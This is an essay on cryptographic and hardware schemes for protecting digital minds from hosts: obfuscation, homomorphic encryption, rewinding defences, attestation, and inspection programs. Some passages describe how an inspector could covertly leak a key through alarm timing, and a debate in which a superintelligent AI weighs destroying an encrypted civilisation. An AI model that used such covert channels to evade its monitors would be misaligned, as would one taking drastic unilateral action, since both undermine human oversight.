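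|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which the designer raises for more security, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. The test therefore does hardly better than random guessing at identifying which circuit the attacker has.

This definition doesn't require the output to be hard to read. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard for Low-T-Depth Quantum* (2025) describes a method that satisfies it but would take far too long to run. The method searches all circuits with the same size and function as the original and outputs the first in alphabetical order. Equivalent circuits of the same size therefore produce the same output, but that output might be easy to read.

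Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides a mind's state as well as any other method could in a program of the same size. Suppose some program behaves exactly like the mind in its home and conceals the mind's state. Obfuscating that program reveals nothing more, because anyone who had it could obfuscate it themselves. If the ordinary version of the mind is padded to the same size, its obfuscated form is indistinguishable from the obfuscated form of the first program, so it must conceal the state just as well. The argument does not show that a program that conceals the state exists. Christiano's controller makes it more plausible that one does, because the stored brain data are already encrypted and the obfuscation has to hide only the key and the intermediate results of each step.

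### What obfuscation costs

By 2020 cryptographers had shown how to build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from assumptions that, according to Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), "make real-world sense". The construction was a theoretical achievement, but Christiano put the slowdown from running obfuscated code nearer to 10,000,000,000 than to 10. With a slowdown of 10,000,000,000, a computer that could otherwise run an emulation in real time would need about 317 years to run one second of it in obfuscated form.

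He doubts that research will ever make obfuscation efficient enough to apply to the whole person, so he suggests obfuscating only the controller. The bulk of the work could use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, and he guesses that this would end up 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computation. Alternatively, an untrusted computer could do the work and prove that it had done it correctly. He could imagine the overhead of such proofs being a factor closer to 2 than to 100. The proofs don't hide the data, so the calculation would have to be private already. For that privacy, he hopes to exploit the regular structure of a brain simulation, since only the state of the brain needs to be hidden, not the fact that a brain is being simulated.

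He would not be surprised by a total slowdown of a factor of 2, and he finds 10 or 10,000 quite plausible too, so the slowdown is effectively unknown. At a factor of 10,000, one second of experience would take almost three hours.

Five years later, practical obfuscation is still a research goal. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*, the Ethereum co-founder called the running times "literally galactic" in a June 2026 essay and wrote that cautious parameter choices lead to expected running times longer than the lifetime of the universe. He compared the field to zk-SNARKs, a kind of short cryptographic proof, around 2010. Those proofs later became practical, so he expects researchers to reduce obfuscation's running times by many orders of magnitude too.

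In *Diamond iO* (2025, last revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park replace one slow stage of the standard construction of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) with matrix multiplication. They estimate that this makes the stage at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster, but the figure compares two estimates and covers only that stage. Decryption, another stage, now takes up almost all the running time, and they still describe iO as "far from practical". The scheme also depends on a new mathematical assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to attack.

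In its roadmap *Machina iO*, the Ethereum research team PSE planned to obfuscate programs with at least 64 bits of input, the equivalent of eight characters of text, in the third quarter of 2026. It rated the roadmap as 10% complete. Programs with far fewer input bits have little need for obfuscation, because a table of every possible input and its output does the same job. Christiano's controller would have to read at least a digital signature at every step, and a common kind of signature has 512 bits.

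Buterin, PSE and *Diamond iO*'s first author all have ties to Ethereum, which would benefit from obfuscation. This gives them reason to be optimistic, so their agreement that it is not yet usable is fairly strong evidence. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026), written outside that group, reaches the same conclusion. It finds that the best recent method increases a circuit's size by little more than a constant factor in the mathematical limit, but that the overhead is still too large for the paper's own program, which is tiny compared with a brain.

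### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption is much closer to practical use and needs no trusted chip. If Enc encrypts, Dec decrypts and Eval carries out a calculation f on encrypted data, then

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

A person could encrypt 4 and 5, have a stranger's computer add the encrypted numbers, and then decrypt the result themselves to get 9. The stranger would learn none of the three numbers. If a host applied an emulation's update rule to encrypted data in the same way, it could run the mind without being able to read it.

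Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021) is a layperson's attempt to find out whether security measures could prevent the torture of emulations. It quotes a programmer who had written a prototype encrypted neural network for the US Department of Defense. He warned that such encryption restricts which calculations are possible or else "takes a million years". Addition and multiplication are comparatively easy, but neural networks also need operations such as replacing every negative number with zero. This requires a comparison, and comparisons on encrypted numbers are slow.

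Since then, the time needed to run a small model on encrypted data has fallen to minutes. In *THOR*, Moon, Yoo and colleagues (2024) ran BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on encrypted text in 10.43 minutes on one graphics processor. An ordinary run takes a few milliseconds, so the slowdown was roughly 100,000-fold. Newer systems are probably faster, but at that ratio one second of an emulation's life would take more than a day to compute. Protecting an emulation would also be harder because its parameters need to be hidden, whereas Moon and colleagues encrypted only the user's text and left the model's weights readable.

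Homomorphic computation produces encrypted results, which somebody has to decrypt before the mind can speak to anyone. Whoever has the key can also decrypt the mind. *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, explains that existing systems divide the key among a committee whose members decrypt results jointly. No single member can read the data, but users have to trust the committee and depend on enough members being available. An emulation would have to trust a group of people who could read its mind if they colluded, instead of trusting a chip maker.

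Homomorphic encryption also lets the host run any function f on the encrypted mind, including one that edits it. The host can usually encrypt its own inputs and feed them in too, although it can't see the results.

| What the host tries | Homomorphic encryption alone | Obfuscated home alone |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mind's state | Fails without the decryption key | Fails |
| Edit the state | Works, but the host can't see the effect | Fails the controller's signature check |
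| Send sensations straight to the mind | Works, but the host can't see the reaction | Fails, because the home filters every message |
| Run a second copy | Works, but the host can't read its output | Works, and the host can read whatever it chooses to send out |
| Restore an earlier state and try other inputs | Works, but the host can't compare the replies | Works, and the host can compare the replies |

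This matters for Christiano's more efficient design, in which most of the computation runs under homomorphic encryption and an obfuscated controller checks and decrypts the results. The controller would refuse to decrypt anything from an unauthorised run, but it couldn't prevent the run. A thief who wanted the mind's labour or secrets would get nothing, but a sadist might be satisfied with knowing that the mind was suffering, if an encrypted computation can suffer at all. The design may therefore protect less against cruelty than full obfuscation would.

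### Hiding which memory the mind uses

A trusted chip that decrypts the mind internally needs far less computation than either method, but encryption doesn't hide which memory addresses the chip reads. A human-scale mind won't fit inside one chip, so most of its data must sit in ordinary memory outside, where the host can watch those reads. If the chip fetches the same blocks whenever a particular friend's name comes up, the host can tell when the mind is thinking about that friend without decrypting the blocks.

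Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1996), in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, showed how to close this leak, assuming a shielded processor with a small private memory and the existence of one-way functions. The simplest solution is to read the entire memory every time the program needs one item, which for an emulation would mean reading a petabyte or more each time. Their more efficient method keeps moving and re-encrypting the blocks of memory, so that the sequence of addresses looks the same whatever the program is doing. The slowdown grows only as a power of the logarithm of the running time, and they proved that it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm. For a petabyte in blocks of four kilobytes, the base-2 logarithm of the number of blocks is about 38, so a slowdown of several dozen times is a reasonable first guess.

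An emulation might avoid even this overhead if its software updates every neuron and synapse in a fixed order at every step. The sequence of memory addresses would then always be the same, so it would reveal nothing. But designers are likely to want to save time by skipping inactive neurons, and the memory accesses would then show which neurons were active. Neither approach hides how long the program runs or what it sends out, and both fail if the host can open the chip.

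### Why software cannot prevent rewinding

None of these methods stops the host from restoring an earlier state. Sealed storage had the same problem, a lack of freshness, and a hardware counter solved it. Christiano states that software cannot solve it on a classical (non-quantum) computer.

At any moment the mind's encrypted state is a finite string of bits that the host can copy and later restore. What the program does next depends only on that string and the inputs it receives. The program can't detect a rerun by checking a clock, a counter or a random number, because the value comes either from the state the host restored or from an input the host supplies. The second run is therefore identical to the first until the host changes an input, and the program has no basis for refusing to continue. Obfuscation doesn't help, because the host can restore the encrypted state without understanding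 it.

Rewinding can defeat even a very careful person. Christiano imagines an attacker who saves a snapshot of the person and tries a billion inputs on it until the person responds as the attacker wants. If the person would lower their guard in one situation out of a million, an attacker who tries a million independent situations has a 63% chance of finding one where they do, and a billion attempts make success practically certain. The person may also have disclosed something in an earlier run they no longer remember. Christiano concludes that people in such homes would be safe from the worst abuses but "still can't really trust the basic nature of their reality".

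By the same argument, a solution needs something outside the program that the host cannot restore to an earlier state. Unchained reports that Buterin recognises the same gap in obfuscation and would close it with a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. One of Christiano's readers also suggested a blockchain. Christiano himself proposes a trusted counter, a supply of devices that each reveal one of two secrets, and a quantum state.

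### A trusted counter

The simplest of his proposals is a small tamper-resistant device with a secret signing key and a counter. Whenever the host gives it an input x, the device signs x together with the counter's current value and then raises the counter by one. The obfuscated controller accepts an input only if the device has signed it with the number of the mind's current step.

Suppose the counter and the mind are both at 41 and the host saves a snapshot. The host then sends the message "your sister is calling". The device signs (message, 41) and moves to 42, the controller accepts the message, and the person answers. Next the host restores the snapshot and sends a threat instead. The snapshot requires a signature with the number 41, but the device will now sign only (threat, 42), so the controller will not run. The snapshot will never accept any input except the message about the sister.

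However, it will accept that message as often as the host likes, because the host still has the original signature and can present it again. Each time, the person will relive the call exactly as before. Christiano's name for his goal, "the right to a single timeline", is accurate, because the protocol allows one history but does not limit how many times the host plays it. An interrogator gains nothing from a repeat, since the answers are always the same. But if two runs contain twice as much experience, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, a host who had recorded one terrible hour could multiply that experience without limit by replaying it.

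The protocol also leaves the mind permanently stuck at step 41 if the power fails after the device signs (message, 41) but before the host stores the signature. The device could prevent this by keeping its latest signature and repeating it on request.

In return, the device is much simpler than the enclaves of the previous section. It handles only inputs, or fingerprints of them, and has no access to the mind. An attacker who extracts its signing key can rewind the mind but still can't read or edit it, whereas extracting an enclave's keys may let them read the whole mind. Christiano points out that a trusted third party could do the same job over a network if the mind were willing to wait for a reply before every new input, and he sees trust in someone outside as the essential requirement.

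A person can still copy themselves deliberately by asking for a second device's public key, checking that the manufacturer has signed it, and setting up the copy to obey that device. A person could also start without this protection and add the counter later, once there was hardware they trusted. Any copy made before then would remain unprotected.

### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Christiano thinks an even simpler kind of hardware might be enough. Each device contains two secrets and will reveal either of them, but never both. The manufacturer gives each device a serial number n and stores two signatures in it, one on (n, 0) and one on (n, 1).

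At every step, the mind has a list of 100 such devices. The host provides the next input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step. The controller hashes all of this into 100 bits and shows them to the host, which has to open each device on the side its bit specifies. The controller checks the 100 signatures and only then runs the step.

Suppose there are four devices instead of 100, and the first input gives the string 0110. The host takes secret 0 from the first device, secret 1 from the second and third, and secret 0 from the fourth. It then restores the snapshot and tries another input, which gives 0011. Now it needs secret 0 from the second device and secret 1 from the fourth, but both devices have already revealed the opposite secret. With 100 devices, the strings for two different inputs would typically differ in about 50 places.

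A 100-bit string is rather short for this purpose. An attacker who can vary the wording of two messages needs only about 2^50 attempts to find a pair with the same hash, which is feasible on ordinary computers. Using 256 devices at each step would remove the problem. The scheme also uses up devices quickly. At 100 per step, a mind that accepted one input a second would use 8.64 million a day, so the scheme suits a mind that lives mostly in its own home and receives occasional messages.

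In *One-Time Programs*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) used devices called one-time memories, which reveal only one of their stored secrets, to build programs that can run only once, on a single input. They proved that any efficient program can be converted into this form, assuming that one-way functions exist and that the devices reveal only one secret. Software alone cannot achieve this, because the user could copy the program before running it.

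In the basic construction, the programmer encrypts every logic gate of the program separately and puts two keys for each input bit into a one-time memory, one for 0 and one for 1. The user's choice of keys fixes the input and unlocks exactly one path through the gates. This avoids iO, but somebody has to prepare a new set of encrypted gates for every run. At tens of bytes per gate, and optimistically assuming one gate per arithmetic operation, one second of a human-scale emulation would need hundreds of exabytes. Christiano's combination uses fewer resources because it reuses the controller and consumes only the small devices.

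### What the device itself has to withstand

In *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security*, Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2004) asked what a device needs to stay secure if an attacker can't read its secret memory but can alter it. In their model, the attacker may change the secret in any way a computer could calculate and then watch how the device behaves.

An attacker who can change individual bits of a device's memory can steal its signing key. The attacker sets the key's first bit to 0 and asks for a signature. If the signature is valid, the bit was already 0; if not, it was 1, and the attacker restores it before trying the next bit. A 256-bit key takes 256 rounds. Gennaro and colleagues proved that no algorithm is secure against such attackers in the most general setting. They then showed that encryption and signatures can be made provably secure with two additions: an unalterable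 part of the device that checks the secret against a signature from the manufacturer, and a mechanism that destroys the device if the check fails.

Both conditions cause problems for a mind. A manufacturer's signature can cover a fixed key, but Christiano's counter changes with every use, so it would have to sit in the tamper-proof part of the device. Otherwise an attacker could set it from 42 back to 41. Self-destruction protects the key by destroying the device, but a mind that obeys only that device could then never accept another input. A clumsy attack, or a fault that resembled one, would therefore end the mind's life.

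### A quantum key that works once

Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano therefore suggests replacing the trusted device with a small quantum computer that the host could own and the mind would not have to trust. He calls the idea vague but gives it at least 85% odds of working once experts have filled in the missing parts.

In outline, the quantum computer holds 100 secrets, each a superposition of two numbers that give the same result under a hard-to-reverse function. Measuring a secret yields one of the numbers and destroys the other, and finding both is infeasible. The machine can also prove that a secret is still intact. Before each step, the controller sends encrypted instructions that turn the old secrets into new ones, and it requires measurements showing that the change is irreversible. To make an authorised copy, the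 machine would expand its 100 secrets to 400, use up 200 in checks and give each copy 100 of the remaining 200.

Researchers have since developed *one-shot signatures*, which come close to supplying the missing part. Each has an ordinary public key and a secret key that is a quantum state, and signing a message destroys the secret key. Muraleedharan and colleagues formally require that no efficient quantum attacker can produce a public key together with valid signatures on two different messages, except with negligible probability. This requirement covers attackers who generate the keys themselves, as a hostile host would.

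Such signatures could fit simply into Christiano's scheme. The host signs each new input together with the public key for the following step, and the controller accepts an input only if its signature matches the public key received in advance. To try a second input on an old snapshot, the host would need a second signature from a key that no longer exists.

The quantum approach dates from 2020, but its original security proof had a critical flaw that researchers repaired only in 2025. Muraleedharan and colleagues, who work for two quantum technology companies, published the first detailed circuits in June 2026. Their version omits the obfuscation that makes the scheme secure, because obfuscation still takes too much computation. The quantum approach removes the trusted device, but it needs obfuscation, which is already the main obstacle, for a second purpose. It also needs a trusted party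 to generate some public data at the start.

Christiano lists further limits. An attacker whose quantum computer could run the entire home in superposition could undo a step and try again, and Christiano expects machines of that size to exist eventually. Copies made before the quantum secret was set up can each go through the set-up separately. Every input has to wait for the quantum computer. Since the key is a fragile physical state, any accident that destroys it between inputs would strand the mind, much as a broken counter would.

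### What even a perfect scheme leaves open

In the discussion of *Secure homes for digital people*, one critic pointed out that the host can still delete the mind, and has no reason to keep one that refuses to run on the host's terms. The critic concluded that the scheme helps only against captors who would enslave or torture a person but would hesitate to delete one painlessly, and doubted that many such captors exist. Another participant replied that a captor who knew about the protection would not bother to run the mind at all. The critic granted that this would ruin any business that relied on forced labour. The participant's reply seems correct for stolen copies when the original is safe elsewhere, but it doesn't help someone whose only copy is held by a captor.

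The single-timeline rule makes backups, the usual protection against deletion, nearly useless, because running a backup is a form of rewinding. A backup from last month will accept only the inputs that the person has received since then, in the same order and with the original signatures. Somebody with the full record of those inputs could bring the backup up to date, but if a hostile host held the person, the record is probably lost too. The critic suggested letting trusted parties certify that the main copy is lost, after which the backup could accept new inputs, but asked whether anyone would be content to go back to who they were ten years ago. The exception would also give anyone who could deceive or threaten those parties a way to rewind the person.

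The person inside is another weak point. Christiano concedes that somebody might persuade him to hand over his own code, especially after many attempts on rewound copies. He could deny himself the ability to inspect the code, or restrict himself in other ways, but he expects that enough persuasion would still get him into trouble. The home's software might also contain a mistake that an attacker could find with trillions of malicious inputs. He thinks that would be fatal with present methods of software engineering unless the home were extremely simple. In the long run, though, he expects a secure home to be easier to write than cryptography that runs fast enough.

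A captive who stays inside a home and ignores every hostile message is in solitary confinement, as the critic observed. Others replied that the captive could pause, create companions, or talk to friends in homes of their own. But the host controls the connection and can cut it. Bringing a friend inside under the same protection would multiply the slowdowns, so two layers that each slow a mind by a factor of 10 would make the friend 100 times slower. When asked why people wouldn't keep physical control of their own hardware, one participant answered, "That's plan A". But the participant expected most digital people to live in dense computing centres so that they could talk at a reasonable speed, and therefore to depend on somebody else's infrastructure.

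The objection that seems hardest to answer came from a reader who argued that an attacker could collect a digital mind's inputs and outputs and train a model to imitate it. If the model had already learned to imitate people in general, it might need surprisingly little material. The attacker could then test threats and flattery on the imitation as often as necessary and use whatever worked on the real mind. This would achieve much of what rewinding the mind achieves, without tampering with it. The reader suggested that the mind could pass everything it said through a rephrasing program to remove personal patterns, or speak only to people who keep few records, but admitted that either would make lasting friendships difficult.

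No advance in cryptography can remove this risk. Even a virtual black box, the ideal that Barak and colleagues proved unattainable in general, would let an attacker learn whatever the outputs reveal. Researchers have measured how much the outputs of AI models reveal, but not those of emulations. An imitation would probably lack most of the person's memories, like the language model trained on a diary that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, so it might not count as a second victim. It could still be good enough to do the person's job or to find an argument that persuades them to grant access.

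## Whether a mind can verify its protection, and whether outsiders can verify its treatment

Sealed keys and obfuscated homes work the same way whether or not the mind inside believes in them. Witham asked whether the mind itself could ever tell that it had privacy. Nobody seems to have answered him in 1993. One archived copy of his post on the cypherpunks list shows no replies, though somebody may have replied on the extropians list or in a message the archive doesn't link to his.

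In a related thread that day, a subscriber worried that privacy built into a system's architecture would let its builders oppress the users, "all the while convincing them that the system is secure". Hughes (1993), in *Crypto anarchy in a VW?*, replied that the list's members would build in the privacy themselves, and that what mattered was who decides. That is a fair answer for people who can build their own system, but it doesn't help a mind running on a system someone else built.

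### A check the host can stage

Suppose a host runs an emulation on an ordinary computer with no protection. The emulation asks for a remote attestation, a signed statement of what software the machine is running, and the host gives it a plausible forgery. If the emulation checks the signature on a calculator in its virtual office, the calculator displays "valid" because the host controls it too. Calling a friend for a second opinion doesn't help, because the host can impersonate the friend.

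Let P mean that the mind is protected and V that it sees a check succeed. If checks always succeed on protected machines, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(P | V) = Pr(P) / [Pr(P) + Pr(V | not P) × (1 − Pr(P))]

If every unprotected host can fake a successful check, Pr(V | not P) is 1 and the right-hand side equals Pr(P). A mind that estimated a 90% chance of being protected before the check should keep its estimate at 90% afterwards. If only one unprotected host in a thousand could fake the check, the same mind could raise its estimate to about 99.99%.

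Copying makes it even harder for a mind to verify its protection. One copy could run on protected hardware while a host shows 99 unprotected copies a faked version of the same successful check. A copy that knows this and cannot tell which one it is should probably put its chance of being protected at 1%.

Witham allowed the mind a humanoid robot with enough computing power to run the mind. A mind that really reached the robot could walk away from the host and buy its own calculator. But the host could simulate the robot, the street and the shop, so a mind that reached the robot would have privacy but no proof that it was really there.

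### A genuine key in the mind's memory

The mind is better off if it learned the vendor's real public key before it was uploaded and the host can control its inputs but cannot change the mind itself. The host can't forge a signature that matches the key, so a false attestation would fail a correctly performed check. But the check is hard to do, because a common kind of signature involves arithmetic on numbers of up to 78 digits and the host controls any paper or calculator in the virtual world. A human emulation would have to do the arithmetic in its head, while an AI system with reliable arithmetic in its own program might manage it. Even then, a host that owned one genuine protected machine could pass on that machine's valid attestation while running the mind somewhere else.

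A secret phrase would be easier for a human to use. Witham supposed that people could memorise things that nobody could decode from a memory dump. The person and a friend could agree on a phrase before the upload. The friend would later check the protected machine from outside and send the phrase encrypted so that only that machine could decrypt it. A mind that heard the phrase would know that the friend had checked the machine it was running on.

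This version fails because, as Witham worried, the host could torture an unprotected copy until it gave up the phrase. The person could instead memorise only the phrase's hash and never learn the phrase itself. If the phrase were long and random, a tortured copy could then reveal nothing that would help the host produce it. But the mind would have to compute a hash in its head to check the phrase, which brings back the problem of mental arithmetic.

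Both methods fail if the host can edit the mind. The host could replace the vendor's key in the mind's memory with its own, and the mind would then accept the host's forgeries even if it carried out the check correctly. If an AI system keeps its memory as plain text, the host could do this with a text editor. For an emulation, the host would need to know how the brain stores a long number. It might be easier instead to make the emulation feel that it had finished the check.

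Rewinding requires no such skill. If the mind becomes suspicious, the host can restore it to its state before the check and change what it observes, repeating this until it no longer becomes suspicious. So a mind can rely on its own check only if the host can neither edit nor rewind it, which is most of what it was trying to find out. The mind seems unable to solve this problem without outside help.

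### Checks that do not depend on the mind

A distant friend is in a much better position than the mind. She has her own computer, she can get the vendor's public key from a source the host doesn't control, and nobody can rewind her. Attestation can show her that a genuine chip is running emulator version 1, as long as the chip's signing key has stayed secret, but not whether an unprotected copy is running elsewhere.

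The friend may be able to verify the machine even if the mind cannot. The mind's safety depends less on either of them verifying it than on the data key reaching only machines where the protection is real. The obfuscated controller in *Secure homes for digital people* and the processor in sealed storage both make their checks without the mind's involvement, so a host cannot get past them by deceiving the mind.

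The friend could hold the data key and send it only after checking the machine. The mind is an encrypted file throughout this procedure, so the host cannot deceive it. Once running, the mind can reason that if every copy of it was encrypted with that key, and the key went only to protected machines, then it must be on a protected machine. This reasoning is valid, but the mind can't confirm either premise, and a copy stolen before the encryption would wrongly reach the same conclusion.

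This partly answers Witham's question about a person preparing for uploading. While they still have a body, they can buy computers from several shops, get the vendor's key from several sources and appoint several friends. The scan is probably the most dangerous moment, because the scanner handles the brain data before anyone has encrypted it.

An upload that wants to move to another machine can check that machine remotely before it moves. Fabulich (2003), in *Uploads and Palladium*, discussed this case with Hal Finney on the extropians list. Palladium was Microsoft's planned trusted-computing system, and critics feared that it would let Microsoft control what people did with their own computers. Fabulich pointed out that an upload deciding whether to send itself to such a machine is in Microsoft's position rather than the ordinary user's, because it wants proof that the recipient will do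 with the software only what the upload allows.

The upload can trust that proof only if its present machine is protected. Otherwise the host can fake the second machine. A chain of moves is therefore no safer than the first machine in it. If only the mind can release its key, attackers have a reason to deceive it. A safer design would require both the mind's consent and a check by the program, so that a deceived mind couldn't send itself to an unprotected machine.

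### What a public blockchain could tell the mind

One of Christiano's readers proposed a way for an emulation to learn something about the outside world without trusting any particular person. The emulation would refuse to run unless it could read from and post to a popular blockchain. The blockchain would use proof of work, where computers add each block of records by solving a puzzle that takes a great deal of calculation, and every block would carry a timestamp.

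A host could show the emulation an old version of the blockchain. To guard against this, the emulation would post a message to the chain and wait for many new blocks to appear after it. If the chain's date is 2060 and the blocks arrive, either the year is 2060 or somebody has used a lot of computing power to deceive the emulation.

The cost of a false chain is easy to estimate. Let k be the number of blocks the emulation waits for, T the usual time between blocks, and q the host's computing power as a fraction of the network's. On average, the host needs

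time = k × T / q

With ten-minute blocks, a wait of 144 blocks takes one day on the real chain. A host with 1% of the network's computing power would need about 100 days to fake those blocks. The emulation would not notice the delay, because the host could pause it between blocks so that it experienced only one day.

The proposer acknowledged this possibility, and also that the host might control a large share of the world's computing power or stage the attack in a distant future when computing is cheap. If computers became 10,000 times faster, a host with the same budget could produce that day of false blocks in under 15 minutes. One false chain can also contain messages from many emulations, so a host could deceive thousands of them while spending little on each. The proposer suspected that proof of stake, in which owners of the chain's currency approve the blocks, would work even better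 if the emulations could trust those owners.

The emulation could also use the true chain to count its copies. It would regularly post its name, a hash of its state and a pointer to its previous message, and wait for confirmation before continuing. If too many messages appeared under its name, it would stop. Copies could leave one another encrypted messages and agree to more copying if they were being treated well. Hosts could build a reputation on the chain, and news articles stored there would make it harder to give different emulations different versions of history.

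The proposer noted that this method limits the number of distinct copies but not the number of exact ones. An exact rerun posts the same message with the same hash, so the host can play back the blocks it recorded the first time. An interrogator can also rewind the emulation between posts, just as between saves to disk, without producing any false blocks. The emulation could prevent this by posting every input before responding, but each reply would then have to wait for new blocks.

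The proposer assumed that each emulation already lived in a secure home like the one Christiano described. With that protection, the blockchain could give an emulation good evidence of the date, its average speed and the number of its distinct copies. The assumption is essential because on an unprotected machine the host could edit the emulation's belief about what the chain contained, so the emulation could not use the chain to discover that it was unprotected.

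### Surprise inspections

Encryption that protects a mind from its host can also hide abuse from outsiders, which raises the question of who may look inside. Fabulich noted that uploads reverse the libertarian principle that people may do whatever they like on their own computers with legitimately acquired data. When the data are a person, he wrote, "*the data itself has rights*". But he left open whether it could be moral to run cruel simulations on one's own hardware if they harmed nobody outside the simulation.

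In an online discussion of cruelty to emulations, one participant proposed an association to prevent it. Members would deal only with each other and accept random surprise inspections of their computers. The association would expel anyone it found mistreating emulations. Anyone willing to follow the rules could join, and members would use violence to keep everyone else from having the technology to make emulations.

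A critic replied that this would achieve little without a broad consensus against torturing emulations, because members would gain little from associating with one another and might lose the fight with outsiders. People might also choose harsh simulations, so an inspector would need a way to distinguish these from torture and confirm consent. Another participant adapted the rules to ordinary homes, with surprise inspections for mistreated children, spouses, elderly relatives and pets, and did not expect anyone to adopt them. When others answered that governments already do something similar, the participant pointed out that the police need a reason to enter, whereas under these rules anyone could audit a home at any moment.

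That comparison has some force, but emulations may need more inspection than children do. Teachers, doctors and neighbours can notice an injured child and give the police a reason to act. Nobody outside the machine sees a captive emulation, so the police might never have grounds for suspicion.

Occasional visits by human inspectors are poorly suited to monitoring fast emulations. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain lives through a year in less than nine hours. If inspectors arrive at random about once a month, the chance that they visit during that time is roughly 1%. On sealed hardware they would find only encrypted data, and a host who learned they were coming could instantly erase the data key, destroying both the victim and the evidence. A program inside the protected area would have to inspect almost continuously.

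One participant in the discussion thought that even a willing inspector would fail, because there seemed to be no "torture-free" way to tell whether particular code involved torture. Rice's theorem in computer science offers some support, because it rules out any general method for deciding from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

But an inspector doesn't need a method that works for every possible program. The association could allow only emulators that reviewers had already examined. An inspector could also read the state of a mind that was already running, which would cause no additional suffering, or check saved data for signs of past mistreatment. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar code that nobody has run, which can't have harmed anyone yet.

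Interpreting the numbers is harder. For a human emulation, inspectors could compare the simulated brain activity with activity that accompanies pain in living people. They have no such reference for an AI system, and they would first have to agree on whether it could suffer.

### Whether refusing to offer proof is evidence of abuse

In another online discussion, participants debated what a superintelligent AI should do if it found a planet-sized computer running a civilisation under homomorphic encryption, with the decryption key lost or hidden. The AI could leave the computer running or replace it with something it knew to be good. One participant argued that hiding the keys conveys information, because the civilisation could have kept limited access open or supplied cryptographic proofs about what was happening inside.

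To see how the unravelling argument works, suppose five hosts treat their minds with different degrees of care, which outsiders would score at 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. Outsiders assume that any host who offers no proof is average for the silent group. The best host gains by proving its 100, since outsiders would otherwise assume it scores 50. The average of the remaining four is 37.5, so the host with 75 also proves its score, and then the hosts with 50 and 25 do the same. Only the worst host has no reason to offer proof, so outsiders can infer from its silence that it scores 0.

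This works if a host loses nothing by providing proof. Suppose instead that it loses the equivalent of 30 points, in slower computation or lost privacy. The two best hosts still provide proof. The host with 50 would be left with 20 if it did, but gets 25, the average of the remaining three, if it stays silent. It therefore stays silent, as do the two worse hosts. At present, a cryptographic proof about an entire emulation would require an enormous amount of computation, if anyone could construct it, so observers can infer very little from a host's silence.

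In another objection, one participant said the argument assumes that civilisations have roughly similar values and that a civilisation's situation reflects what its inhabitants want. The people inside may not have chosen to hide the key. Another participant thought such a civilisation had most likely encrypted itself to defend against an attacker, so fear would explain its silence as well as guilt would. They suggested the attacker might exterminate societies whose balance of pleasure and pain falls below some standard.

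The original argument went as far as supporting the destruction of the silent computer, which seems to be its weakest step. If the silence does indicate abuse, destroying the computer would kill the minds being abused. Unexplained silence is a better reason to investigate the computer than to destroy it.

### An inspection program that both sides could accept

The mechanisms that protect the emulation could also support the digital inspector that Bostrom and Shulman proposed. The emulator would give the data key to one more program, identified by its exact hash and running in its own enclave. This inspector would read the mind, send a signed report of "crime" or "no crime", and erase the rest of its own data.

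The danger for the mind is that the inspector might leak more than it should. An inspector written to leak data could send one bit a day, reporting "crime" for 1 and "no crime" for 0, and reveal a 256-bit data key in 256 days. But so many alarms would attract attention. If reviewers shut down any inspector that raised more than one false alarm a year, it could convey information only through the day it raised the alarm. That would limit the leak to about 8.5 bits a year, so the key would take 30 years to leak. Reports would also have to leave at fixed times, or the program could hide information in the delays.

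The host controls the network and could discard any report of a crime. The inspector should therefore send a report every day, in reply to a fresh random number, and outsiders should treat a missing report as an alarm. A missing report would then be much stronger evidence of wrongdoing, because an honest host can easily supply one. Power cuts would still cause false alarms, so outsiders should visit before concluding that the host is guilty.

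The inspector should also read the mind's state instead of relying on its testimony. A captive mind can't tell a real inspector from the host posing as one, and if the host has punished it for complaining to a fake inspector, it will probably tell the next one that it is being treated well. If the inspector reads the state, the captive doesn't have to trust anyone, though the inspector would still have to consider whether the host had edited the mind to be content.

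An even more private version came up in the discussion of the encrypted civilisation. Whoever runs a homomorphic computation can usually feed in encrypted inputs, so one participant suggested that the AI could add an encrypted copy of itself to examine the civilisation from inside and intervene. The copy could not report back, because its conclusions would be encrypted too. Another participant doubted that the copy could make sense of a foreign world without a manual. An abusive host could also use the same method to insert a torturer just as easily.

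An inspector with restricted reports might satisfy both sides on the machine where it runs, if both trusted the people who had approved its code. But it could not detect a captive on another machine, so a host could keep one contented emulation under inspection and run a stolen copy on a computer with no inspector installed. Attestation shows what a particular machine is running but cannot rule out the existence of others. This is presumably why the association's founder wanted to control who could make emulations, and why Bostrom and Shulman would extend oversight to all hardware that could house digital minds.

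## What laboratory attacks show about tamper resistance

Sealed storage, attestation and a digital inspector all depend on the host being unable to access the secrets inside the chip. Security researchers test this by attacking the hardware, usually telling the manufacturer months before they publish. No emulation exists to attack, and most of this work concerns general-purpose servers, some of them running AI models. For an emulation, the useful findings are which guarantee failed, how much access the attacker needed, and whether anyone could repair the fault.

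### Showing, resisting and responding to tampering

A tamper-evident device shows that someone has opened it, for example with a seal that tears. This helps a digital mind only if someone acting for the mind inspects the seal, and by then the host may have copied the data. A tamper-resistant device takes more time, skill or equipment to break into, for example because it has a hard coating that destroys the chip when scraped off. A tamper-responsive device erases its keys when its sensors detect an intrusion.

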